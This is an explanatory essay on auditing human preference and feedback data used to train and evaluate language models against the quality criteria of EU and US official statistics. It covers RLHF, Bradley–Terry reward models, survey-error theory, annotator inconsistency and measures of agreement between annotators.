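# Auditing Human Preference and Feedback Data by the Quality Standards of Statistical Offices

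## Human feedback data and the quality criteria of official statistics

Human feedback data are records of what people think of the output of AI systems. For example, someone marks the better of two chatbot answers, flags a reply as harmful, or writes the correct answer to a test question so that a program can grade a model against it. AI developers use some of these records to train language models and others to test them, and bad records can undermine either use.

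National statistics offices have collected data from people for much longer than AI developers have, and they work to written quality criteria, which in the European Union are law. An office that publishes an unemployment rate has to explain how accurate the figure is likely to be, how old it is, and whether it can be compared with last year's. An auditor could check a human feedback dataset for much the same things. Researchers have applied some of the statisticians' methods to feedback data, mainly their classification of survey errors, but nobody seems to have published an audit of a feedback dataset against a complete statistical-office framework.

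Preference data are records of people choosing between, ranking or scoring a model's responses. We call these people annotators, whatever their job title.

### How developers make preference data

Preference data are used mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce responses that people would rate highly. Developers turned to RLHF because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Nathan Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that they also did so because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

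A team first chooses the prompts, which are the questions and requests the model will answer. This choice limits what the data can cover. A collection with no medical questions, for example, has no evidence about what people want from medical answers. The model then writes two or more responses to each prompt. Teams prefer to use the model they are training, or a closely related one, because models write differently and comparisons between responses like the model's own are more useful for training it. Data collected this way is called "on-policy", and it is specific to one family of models at one stage of development.

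Developers hire annotators to compare replies, either directly or through a vendor, a company that recruits and organises annotators for several clients. The developer and vendor agree on written instructions, which are often intricate and include priorities and rules for awkward cases. OpenAI released the instructions it used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. An annotator typically sees a conversation and two possible replies on screen, and marks a preference on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so ruled out ties. Lambert notes that in this work and others, the developers reduced the ratings to a choice of A or B before training on them, so a slight preference for A and a strong one leave the same record.

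In longer conversations, annotators usually judge only the final reply. When they judge replies at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the one they chose, so an early choice determines what the later comparisons are about.

Preference data also comes from other sources. Some datasets start with single responses scored from 1 to 5, and developers then pair the top-scored response with a lower-scored one. Chat applications collect thumbs up and thumbs down from their users. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one without an annotator, and AI models often supply judgments in place of people. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. An audit by survey standards would have to start by identifying which records came from a person.

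Collection also changes during a project. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, under which a vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Buyer and vendor spend the first weeks refining the goals and method, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. A statistics office would call those first weeks a pilot and would want to know whether the final dataset includes any data from them. Meta's collection for Llama 2, a larger project, went through 14 stages.

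The chosen response in a finished record only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, so both responses may be wrong.

### From choices to scores

A reward model turns the comparisons into scores. It is a neural network that takes a prompt with a response and returns one number, the reward, as a prediction of how highly people would rate that response. To connect rewards with choices, developers generally use a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

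P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two responses, and P is the probability that an annotator picks A. Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or about 0.73, so the formula predicts that annotators will pick A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. It predicts 50 if the rewards are equal and 88 if A's reward is higher by 2.

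The developer starts with the choices and wants to find the rewards. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing the sum of a penalty, −ln P, over all comparisons, where P is the probability the network gave to the response the annotator chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The penalty is larger for choices the network gave a lower probability, whether the annotator noticed something the network failed to capture or clicked the wrong button.

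The formula uses only the difference between rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same 73 per cent, so a reward has no natural zero, and a score of 2 from one reward model cannot be compared with a score of 2 from another. Scores for different prompts are not comparable either. If annotators compare poems only with poems and tax advice only with tax advice, their choices cannot show whether a given poem deserves a higher score than a given piece of tax advice. The formula also has no term for the person choosing, so a 73–27 split looks the same whether every annotator wavered or two groups firmly disagreed.

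In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the average score. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, because a reward model can give high scores to text unlike anything the annotators saw. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, leave out the separate reward model and apply the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself.) No annotator reads most of the answers produced in this step. A quirk in the original comparisons, such as a liking for long replies, can spread to every subject the model writes about.

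### Evaluation datasets

An evaluation dataset is a fixed set of tasks, with answer keys or human ratings, used to measure a model. Whoever writes an answer key asserts that the answer is correct. This is a stronger claim than a preference between two replies, and other people can often check it.

The tasks in a test must also stay fixed so that the scores of successive models can be compared, whereas teams collect new preference data as their models change. A wrong label used in training alters the model, while a wrong answer key in a test only makes the model's score inaccurate. If 5 keys in 100 are wrong, for example, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95.

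Some tests hardly need human labels. IFEval tests whether models follow exact instructions that a program can check, such as to write a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Arena, by contrast, relies on human votes. It is a public website where visitors compare responses from two models and vote for one or declare a tie, and people use these preference data to rank models. Companies that show users two replies in their own applications may train on the users' choices or may only use them to compare models, and users can't tell which from the screen. An auditor would have to ask, since the same votes might be good enough for one purpose and poor for the other.

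### The criteria in Article 12

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 223/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) is the framework law for European statistics, which national statistics offices produce together with Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Article 12(1) lists seven quality criteria, one of which has a double name. The table gives a shortened definition of each criterion, kept close to the original meaning, and a question it might raise about preference data.

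| Criterion | Meaning in Article 12(1) | A question for a preference dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The degree to which statistics meet users' current and potential needs | Do the comparisons concern qualities that anyone needs the model to have? |
| Accuracy | The closeness of estimates to the unknown true values | How far do the labels depart from what people really prefer? |
| Timeliness | The period between an event or phenomenon and the availability of information about it | How old are the judgments by the time a developer trains on them? |
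| Punctuality | The delay between the release date and the target date | Did the batches arrive when the contract said they would? |
| Accessibility and clarity | The conditions and modalities by which users can obtain, use and interpret data | Can an outsider get hold of the records and the instructions? |
| Comparability | The measurement of the impact of differences in concepts, measurement tools and procedures, in comparisons between areas, sectoral domains or periods | How much of a change in the labels comes from new instructions? |
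| Coherence | The adequacy of data for reliable combination in different ways and for various uses | Can a developer merge this dataset with another one? |

The definition of accuracy calls the true values "unknown" because a statistical office can seldom check its estimates against them. It has to work out the likely size of its errors from what it knows about its methods. Preference data has a more basic problem, which is that a true value may not exist at all.

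Timeliness and punctuality can differ. For example, census tables published three years after census day, on exactly the date the office had announced, are punctual but not very timely.

Comparability has the oddest definition of the criteria because it is defined as a measurement rather than a property of the data. In practice, an office that rewrites its questionnaire must estimate how much of the next change in its figures comes from the new questions. A footnote warning that the questions changed is not enough. Comparability concerns setting figures side by side, while coherence concerns combining data, as when an economist divides output from a business survey by hours worked from a household survey.

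None of the criteria includes a passing threshold. The second paragraph of Article 12 allows laws on particular fields of statistics to set target values and minimum standards. An auditor of preference data would have to find or invent equivalents.

The criteria may also fit feedback data imperfectly, because Article 3 of the regulation defines statistics as "aggregated and representative information characterising a collective phenomenon in a considered population". A file of single choices between replies is not aggregated, and it resembles a stack of completed questionnaires more than a published table. In AI development, the closest equivalents to a published statistic are the fitted reward model, which condenses many choices into one scoring rule, and the league table of models. It matters which of these an audit covers, because a random slip by one annotator does little harm in a reward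 model fitted to a very large number of comparisons, but a great deal of harm to someone who wants to study that one comparison.

The definitions in the table are still in force. The 2015 amendment (European Union, 2015) left the first paragraph of Article 12 unchanged and added detail to the later paragraphs on quality reports, the standard documents in which offices report on each criterion. The European Union amended the regulation again on 27 November 2024, for only the second time since 2009 according to Statistics Poland's *Amendment of Regulation (EC) No 223/2009 on European statistics* (2026). None of the eleven amending points changes Article 12.

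A new Article 17g creates a class of "statistics under development", meaning new outputs that offices are still trying out. These do not have to fulfil all the quality criteria, but when Eurostat publishes them it must state explicitly that they are under development. Developers who release a preference dataset before they know how good it is could usefully adopt the same label.

### The Code of Practice and the American framework

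Article 12 concerns the statistics an office produces. The European Statistics Code of Practice, which dates from 2005, also covers how an office works and how free it is from political pressure. According to *Celebrating 20 years of the European Statistics Code of Practice*, from Luxembourg's statistics office, STATEC, the Code has 16 principles and 84 indicators. The principles deal with the institutional environment, statistical processes and statistical output. Those on output address the same matters as Article 12, and the rest include professional independence, confidentiality, sound methods and the burden on respondents. Outside reviewers periodically check how well an office complies with the Code.

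The authorities revised the Code in 2011 and 2017, and the 2017 edition still seems to be current, since the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (June 2026) cites it. It may soon be replaced. Eurostat's *European Statistics Code of Practice*, a news article on the twentieth-anniversary event in November 2025, quotes Director-General Mariana Kotzeva on the "upcoming revision of the Code", and a panel at the event discussed how the text might take account of artificial intelligence. Anyone who bases an audit on the Code would be wise to name the edition.

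The United States groups the same concerns differently. In 2020 the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, a group of senior statisticians from across the federal government, published a framework with three domains and eleven dimensions. Utility covers relevance, accessibility, timeliness, punctuality and granularity. Objectivity covers coherence and the single dimension of accuracy and reliability. Integrity covers scientific integrity, credibility, computer and physical security, and confidentiality.

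The Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates American GDP, uses the framework. Its director, Vipin Arora (2026), wrote in March that the framework was the best way of thinking about data quality Arora had come across, and that the bureau would work particularly on timeliness and granularity in 2026. Arora also knew of no common definition of data quality that statisticians around the world had agreed on, which suggests that there is no single agreed standard for preference data to meet.

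The American list has two advantages over Article 12 for auditing preference data. First, it includes granularity, or how finely users can break the data down, which has no entry of its own in the European article. An auditor applying this criterion would check whether the file allows separate results for each language, topic or group of annotators, which is impossible if it records only the winning response. Second, the list's integrity domain covers the producer as well as the product. European law covers those matters in the statistical principles of Article 2 and in the Code, so an auditor who used only Article 12 would never ask who decided which records to drop. That question is pressing for human feedback because the company that orders the data is often also the company whose model the data will train or rank.

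Article 12 treats comparability as a separate criterion, while the American framework includes it under coherence. Keeping it separate is probably more useful for preference data, because instructions, annotators and models change so often during collection.

### Reliability and revision

"Reliability" causes confusion between statisticians and AI researchers because they use the word differently. In European statistical offices, it means how close first published figures are to later revised ones. If an office first puts quarterly growth at 0.4 per cent and revises it to 0.5 a year later, the gap of 0.1 percentage points is evidence about reliability. Psychologists, and most people who write about annotation, use the word for whether a measurement comes out the same when repeated. One version of this is repeat consistency, which is how often an annotator gives the same answer to the same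 item on two occasions.

A preference dataset can be perfectly reliable by the statistical office's measure, which compares the first figures with the latest, even when its repeat consistency is no better than chance. This would happen if annotators clicked at random and the developer never changed the data after release, because the first and latest figures would be identical.

Official texts also differ on what "reliability" means. Article 2 of the European Union's regulation uses the word for a general principle, that statistics should measure reality as faithfully, accurately and consistently as possible. The American framework is closer to psychologists' usage and takes it to mean consistent results from repeated measurement under similar conditions. The statement "the labels are reliable" is therefore nearly useless in an audit unless someone specifies which meaning is intended.

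Article 12 does not list revision, a documented change to data already released, among its seven quality criteria, though it is easily mistaken for one. The regulation mentions it in Article 16, which has Eurostat and the member states set up a coordinated release and revision policy "if necessary". The Code is firmer and requires offices to follow standard, transparent procedures when they revise data and to analyse their revisions regularly. An auditor who checked only the seven criteria could pass a dataset whose owner had replaced a tenth of the labels without telling users.

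### Total survey error

Article 12 covers accuracy in a single phrase and does not explain where errors come from. Survey researchers classify the sources in a framework called total survey error, which divides the error of a survey result into measurement errors and representation errors. Measurement errors arise between what a researcher wants to know and the recorded answer, for example when the question captures the wrong idea, the respondent misreads it, or a clerk enters the wrong code. Representation errors arise between the population of interest and the people who end up in the data, because the address list has gaps, the sample happens to be unusual, or some people refuse to take part. Statisticians often express the total as mean squared error, which equals the square of the bias plus the variance. Bias is the error that would recur each time the survey was repeated, and variance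 is the scatter between repetitions. A larger sample reduces the variance but not the bias. Lambert lists prefix bias, in which the opening words of a response have too much influence on the choice, among the known faults of preference data. This is a measurement error, and another ten thousand comparisons from annotators with the same habit would not remove it. Using annotators from three countries to judge a model for users in a hundred would be a representation problem. So would a poor choice of prompts, since a preference dataset is a sample of questions as well as people.

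## What a preference label is supposed to measure

An auditor can't estimate the bias of a preference dataset without knowing what would count as the true value, or judge its relevance without a stated need for the data to meet. A statistics office can usually say what a statistic measures and what it is for. The unemployment rate, for example, estimates the share of the labour force that is out of work and looking for a job, and central banks consult it when they set interest rates. A file of clicks on A or B has no definition or purpose attached unless the developer writes them down.

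The case for applying statistical standards to preference data rests on four claims: a label is a measurement, someone can define what it measures, an analyst can separate its errors by source, and people other than the producer rely on it. Accuracy has no meaning unless the label measures something and that something is defined. If nobody can separate the errors by source, an auditor can find that a dataset is bad but not what to fix. And if only the producer relies on the data, their quality arguably matters only to the producer.

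### Labelling as a kind of survey

A labelling task looks much like a web survey, with a question and a few closed answers. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) argues that both also involve the same mental work. In the standard account, a survey respondent understands the question, recalls relevant information, combines it into a judgment and fits that judgment to one of the options. Each step can go wrong. An annotator may read "helpful" as "polite", or may think both replies useless but have only A and B to choose from. People also take shortcuts, which survey researchers call satisficing, such as picking the first acceptable option or skipping the instructions. Opinion questions are the most vulnerable, because people often form the opinion only when asked, and the wording and the previous question influence it.

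Labelling also differs from answering a survey. Survey respondents answer a limited number of different questions, while annotators judge similar items one after another, often for as long as they like. Most survey questions are about the respondent, whereas most labelling questions are about something else, such as a photograph or a product review. Preference data falls between the two, because "which reply is better?" is a question about two texts and also about the person reading them.

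Surveys and labelling projects differ most in purpose. A survey of health insurance asks a sample of adults whether they are insured in order to estimate the share of all adults who are. Developers collect labels on whether posts are offensive so that a model can learn a pattern and apply it to unlabelled posts, not to estimate what share of the public finds a particular post offensive. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers, describes this as the difference between estimating a population parameter and learning a function. Survey researchers sample rare groups in proportion to their numbers and judge their work by its lack of bias, while machine learning developers deliberately collect extra examples of rare cases and judge their work by how well the model handles new cases.

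This limits what an auditor can criticize. A preference dataset in which a third of the prompts are legal questions may be what the developer needs, whereas a survey in which a third of the respondents are lawyers has a problem. Survey standards still apply in two respects. Eckman and colleagues accept that the labels on any single item need not mirror public opinion, but they hold that the dataset as a whole should represent the views of the relevant population and that each label should capture what the annotator thinks.

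### A statistical model of a label

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the comparison into equations. They begin with the usual model of a survey answer:

Y_it = μ_i + ε_it

Here μ_i is the true value for person i, Y_it is the answer that person gives on occasion t, and ε_it is the error. Someone who watches three hours of television a day might report two hours on one occasion and four on another. In labelling, the true value belongs to the item and not to the person answering, so the equation needs another subscript. Annotator i labels item j on occasion t:

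Y_ijt = μ_j + ε_ijt

The error then splits into three parts:

ε_ijt = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

The term β_j is the difficulty of the item. A blurred photograph or an ambiguous sentence can mislead anyone. ρ_i is a lasting tendency of the annotator, such as a lack of expertise. In a fact-checking task, someone without medical knowledge might mark a true statement about vitamin D as false every time it appears. σ_ijt covers passing circumstances like tiredness or noise. A tired annotator might click "false" once on the statement that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, despite knowing it is true.

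A label is usually a category, not a number, so the model treats the sum as a propensity to label correctly. It then converts that propensity to a probability with an S-shaped curve, much as the Bradley–Terry formula does with a difference in rewards. Unlike that formula, the model has a term for the person choosing.

A label is like a measurement in that it has an object, an instrument and errors with a recognisable structure. This assumes that μ_j exists.

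### Four possible targets

Suppose a user asks whether Rome or New York is further north and wants a one-word answer. Reply A is "Rome, though only by about a degree." Reply B is "New York! Those winters are no joke." The correct label depends on what the developer wants it to record.

| Target | Correct label | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator's own taste | B, if this annotator enjoys the joke | The annotator's word |
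| A population's opinion | A split, perhaps 55 to 45 in favour of A | A poll of the whole population |
| Correct application of a rulebook | A tie, if the rules fail any reply longer than the user requested | The text of the rules |
| A fact | A | A map |

Depending on what the label is supposed to measure, an annotator who clicks B has reported a taste accurately, cast one of the 45 minority votes, broken the rules or got the geography wrong. More annotators will improve an estimate of public opinion, but they add nothing when the answer can be checked on a map. For judging whether a response follows the rules, one person who knows the rulebook well is more useful than a hundred who have skimmed it. If the label records individual taste, taking a majority vote would destroy that record.

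Published datasets exist for most of these targets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is meant to measure taste. In it, 1,500 people talked to language models about subjects they chose and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes a reply good. The slider position became a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of harm ratings, has a similar aim. In it, 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, according to their own values. The only fixed points on the scale were an example at each end, and the example at 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle.

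For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave and compared their opinions with the rules in its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. It found broad agreement and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that use the Model Spec as the standard of correctness, measuring how well models follow it. OpenAI revises the Model Spec continually, so a label that was correct under one version may be wrong under the next.

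Measuring a population's opinion also requires choosing the population, which might be the people who use the model or everyone the model affects. Eckman and colleagues leave this choice to later work, though a statistics office would make it before writing any questions.

Commercial preference data probably mixes all four targets. Annotators apply the written rules and use their own taste where the rules don't cover a case. When two replies contradict each other, they may look up the answer or guess. The recorded click looks the same in every case. Collecting annotators' reasons is one way to show which target a label measures. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset from OpenAI that pairs a crowd's preferences on contested prompts with explicit scoring criteria, so a reader can see why people preferred a reply as well as which one they chose.

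The equations can accommodate individual taste. Chew and colleagues give each annotator a personal truth about each item:

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

The new term, δ_ij, is the consistent difference between how annotator i reads item j and how people in general read it. For example, two annotators might disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and each might give the same answer every time. δ_ij is part of what the developer set out to measure if the target is taste, but it is an error if the target is a fact or a rule. Statistics can estimate its size but can't determine whether it is an error, so the developer has to decide that, preferably before collection starts.

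### Whether annotators have a preference to record

Even taste, on which the annotator is the authority, can be hard to measure, because people also answer questions on which they have no view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, often bore little relation to each other. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that something similar happens in preference data, and that researchers have worked hard on combining preferences without checking whether the annotators had any.

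They divide responses into four types. The examples in the table come from PRISM, where they found 44 cases in which one annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt.

| Type | What lies behind the response | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | A routine greeting in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
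| Constructed preference | A judgment assembled on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A fault in the task, or a slip | A reply that merely repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

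The paper recommends leaving out non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where preferences are constructed, fixing the task where it produces artifacts, and training on genuine preferences. To tell these types apart, a developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the replies, or compare answers to several questions about the same value. These checks detect only inconsistency, so they miss cases where one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

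The paper acknowledges that classifying the 44 cases is a matter of judgment. The researchers coded each case partly by content, reasoning that nobody could hold a real preference about a greeting. It is therefore nearly true by definition that all 18 cases with generic content were non-attitudes. PRISM's design suggests another explanation for the greeting's scores. Participants scored up to four models' replies to their opening message together, and a plain "Hi there! How can I help you today?" may deserve a lower score beside a warmer reply than beside a broken one. Kirk and colleagues themselves warn that a sliding scale adds noise to each person's scores because it requires more thought than a simple choice.

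### How often the scores conflict

To measure how common the problem is, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had rated. They used software to score how close the prompts were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum, and kept pairs that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a conflict if the annotator's two ratings were 15 or more points apart. Conflicts appeared in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent).

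Neither figure is a clean measure of repeat consistency. In PRISM, all but one of the 136 conflicting pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the other cases the annotator gave different scores to different replies, which was the purpose of the task. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In an appendix robustness check on a much wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 54.9 per cent conflicted. The 44 cases can't be turned into a percentage because the paper doesn't report how many identical items received matching scores.

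No prompt appears twice in PluriHarms. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar prompts, each rated by about 100 people. One researcher judged three of these pairs to be equivalent and four to differ in how harmful they were, so more than half of the observations should show a gap between the two scores. On the equivalent pairs, which are more informative, annotators' two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8 per cent of cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5 per cent, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 per cent. On the other four pairs, 7.9 per cent of the ratings scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher than the more harmful one.

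People can disagree even about whether two requests are equivalent. In one pair, both requests were for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one annotator scored them 100 and 0. But the average scores were also 15 points apart, which suggests that many people saw some difference. A pair about finding security flaws in an app is better evidence of the effect of wording. Its two versions had nearly the same average, 48.2 and 49.3, but 22.2 per cent of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart. It seems safe to conclude that rewording a request changes some people's harm ratings a great deal. Seven pairs are too few to show how common this is elsewhere.

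According to the paper, carelessness alone does not explain the conflicts, which persist among annotators who pass attention checks. The researchers also found that age, education, politics and personality measures predict almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so a developer could not remove the inconsistency by screening out a particular kind of person.

### Whether inconsistency changes the verdict

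Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent annotators are more lenient. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator in each theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that annotator's scores drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means the theme does not help predict the annotator's scores. Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those above it.

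However, the ratio may not measure inconsistency. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms by having a language model write eleven versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to plainly harmful, and then selecting a varied set that emphasized borderline cases. Prompts on the same theme can therefore deserve very different scores. An annotator who gives 20 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for methods will have a higher ratio than one who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm, but is arguably doing the better job. Scoring by topic would also raise the average, because harmless questions on grim subjects would get high scores. That could produce much of the 13-point gap without anyone being inconsistent.

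The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6 per cent of prompts, but its appendix seems to support a smaller figure. The appendix describes a simulation with panels of five annotators and 50 points as the line between harmless and harmful. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent annotators reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels of inconsistent annotators did so on 11. Only the first comparison shows the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators, and it gives 11.3 per cent. The published figure looks like the two counts added together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 per cent. With so many borderline prompts, some verdicts would certainly flip by chance, but the simulation has no comparison with a random half of the annotators to show how many.

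These criticisms weaken the paper's numbers more than its main argument. A developer who never shows an annotator the same item twice has no evidence that the annotator's answers are stable. Checking is fairly cheap, since in the paper's example, repeating 5 per cent of the items in a $5,000 labelling job costs another $250. Each repeat should come at least 20 items after the original, so that annotators don't just remember their answer, and each annotator needs 15 to 20 repeats for a usable estimate.

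### Separating errors by source

Repeated items also help an analyst work out where errors come from. In the model of Chew and colleagues, estimating an annotator's lasting tendency, ρ_i, requires that annotator's labels on many items that other people have also labelled. Separating a settled personal reading, δ_ij, from a moment's distraction, σ_ijt, requires at least two labels from the same person on the same item, because an analyst can't tell from one label whether a minority answer is a considered view or a slip.

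The true value μ_j and the difficulty β_j are harder to separate, because both belong to the item alone and only their sum can be estimated from the labels. Suppose every annotator marks the false claim "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression" as unverifiable. They are all wrong, but no analysis of the labels will reveal the error. The auditor needs an outside source, such as a medical reference. Questions of taste have no such source, although the truth in those cases is the annotator's own settled view.

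Most preference datasets can't support this kind of analysis. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice. Chew and colleagues needed even richer data and used VariErr, a dataset about logical inference. Four annotators judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and they explained each judgment in writing. Two months later they reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written which.

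The researchers analysed these data under two definitions of error, and the same labels led to opposite conclusions about where the errors came from. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, differences between items were the largest source of variation, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale against 0.30 for annotators. When it meant a label that the annotator later rejected, the order reversed, with 1.19 for annotators and 0.05 for items. The effect of ambiguity also reversed. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a departure from the consensus, partly because the researchers inferred ambiguity from the pattern of labels. The same items had about a third lower odds of an annotator rejecting their own label.

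A third analysis looked at who accepted whose labels during the review. The paper concludes that VariErr fits individual truths better than a single shared one, but the result looks more mixed by the paper's own test. Under individual truths, the variation between label-writers and between particular pairs of people should far exceed the variation between items. The variances were 0.02 for label-writers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was in how strict people were as reviewers. None of the figures about people can be very precise, because there were only four annotators.

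An analyst can separate errors by source only if the data were collected for that purpose and someone has already decided what the labels should measure. Statistical offices face similar limits, and some pay for repeat interviews to learn about measurement error.

### Who relies on the labels

Official statistics exist for outside users, but much preference data is never released. A company orders comparisons between its own model's replies and uses them only for its own training. Because poor labels harm the company's own product first, an internal check might well be enough, and it is hard to see why the company should publish a quality report on the data.

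The claim is stronger for data used outside the organization that made it. Researchers reuse public preference datasets for purposes their makers never planned, as Ghafouri and colleagues did with two of them. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), outside researchers rescored the pairs in several public datasets with a separate reward model, to check whether the reply marked as better also scored higher. In UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from the language model GPT-4, and in HelpSteer, where the labels rest on mean scores, it often did not. This doesn't show whether the labels or the reward model's scores were wrong. Someone deciding whether to train on either dataset would also want to know what its labels were meant to record, which can't be learned from those scores.

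The case for outside scrutiny is strongest for evaluation datasets, because customers and regulators may act on a score without seeing the labels behind it. In most commercial labelling, developers also buy and rely on labels produced by a vendor's annotators, so they have reason to demand a quality report even if the public never reads it.

People who use the finished model are a harder case. They depend on the labels only through everything the developer did afterwards, and most would have no use for the data. They are roughly like a pensioner whose payments rise with an official price index. The pensioner benefits if someone competent reads the index's quality report, even though the pensioner will never read it.

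### If the model works anyway

Many engineers would say that none of this matters much, because a preference dataset is only a means of training a model. In their view, the labels were good enough if the model gives good answers, and the developer will find out from testing if it doesn't.

The mathematics behind this view is solid. Suppose 73 of 100 attentive annotators would choose A over B, but 40 of the 100 click at random instead. The remaining 60 give A about 44 votes and the random clickers add about 20, so A still wins by 64 to 36. The gap in reward under the Bradley–Terry formula shrinks from 1 to about 0.57, but the reward model still scores A higher, and more data will make that result more certain. Even a large number of non-attitudes might therefore do little damage, provided they are random.

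The result changes if the errors lean in one direction. If those 40 people always choose the longer reply, and B is longer, A gets only the 44 votes and loses. More data will then make the reward model's wrong estimate more precise. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency in harm ratings leans towards leniency, although their evidence is open to the doubts above. They also argue against handling the problem with extra terms for annotators and items in a single noise model, because this would blur the difference between types of response that need different treatment. They would remove a score for a greeting, but ask a better question where a score depends on wording.

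Developers often use human labels to judge a model as well as to train it. When a company reports that people prefer its new model, annotators or users made the comparisons. Many developers now have a language model do the judging, but they usually justify this by showing that its verdicts agree with people's, so any fault in the human verdicts carries over. An evaluation can catch faults in the training labels that its own labels don't share. If the annotators misunderstood the instructions in a way the evaluators didn't, an evaluation by outsiders would probably expose the mistake. But if annotators and evaluators both like long replies, the model will learn to write them and will score well for it.

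The engineers are right about tasks where something other than a person can check the result. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a bad preference label in the training data can't change that result. Developers are moving more of their training to such tasks, where human preferences matter less. Preferences remain important for harm, tone, political balance and advice, where no such check exists and the target is hardest to define.

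Nobody has yet measured how much label validity affects a finished model in these areas. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model. The obvious experiment is to compare a reward model trained on all the labels with one trained only on the consistent ones, but the experimenters would first have to decide whose labels to evaluate both models against.

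## Disagreement between annotators and what it shows

Few preference datasets repeat items, so developers who want evidence about label quality usually measure agreement between annotators instead. They give the same comparison to two or more people and report how often the choices match. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how the developer collected the labels and which ones it discarded before calculating agreement.

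### Three measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand, but two people choosing at random between A and B will agree half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For scales with several steps, researchers often use a weighted version, which counts "A much better" against "B much better" as a far bigger mismatch than two neighbouring options.

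Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement that would result from shuffling all the labels among the items. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even when some skip items, so it suits preference data, where hundreds of people may each label a small part of the file. Even so, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) chose weighted kappa over alpha for *HelpSteer2*, NVIDIA's dataset of rated replies, because their roughly 1,000 annotators rarely labelled the same items.

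Correcting agreement for chance can mislead when nearly all the labels are the same. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, two people checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5 per cent, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5 per cent, so kappa is 0. The checkers may still have done an excellent job, but one rejection is too few to tell whether they would agree about what to reject.

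All three measures compare annotators with each other and not with the true value, so they don't measure accuracy. If everyone prefers the longer reply out of habit, agreement will be high and the labels will share a bias. Two careful people with different tastes will have low agreement even though both have reported their preferences correctly.

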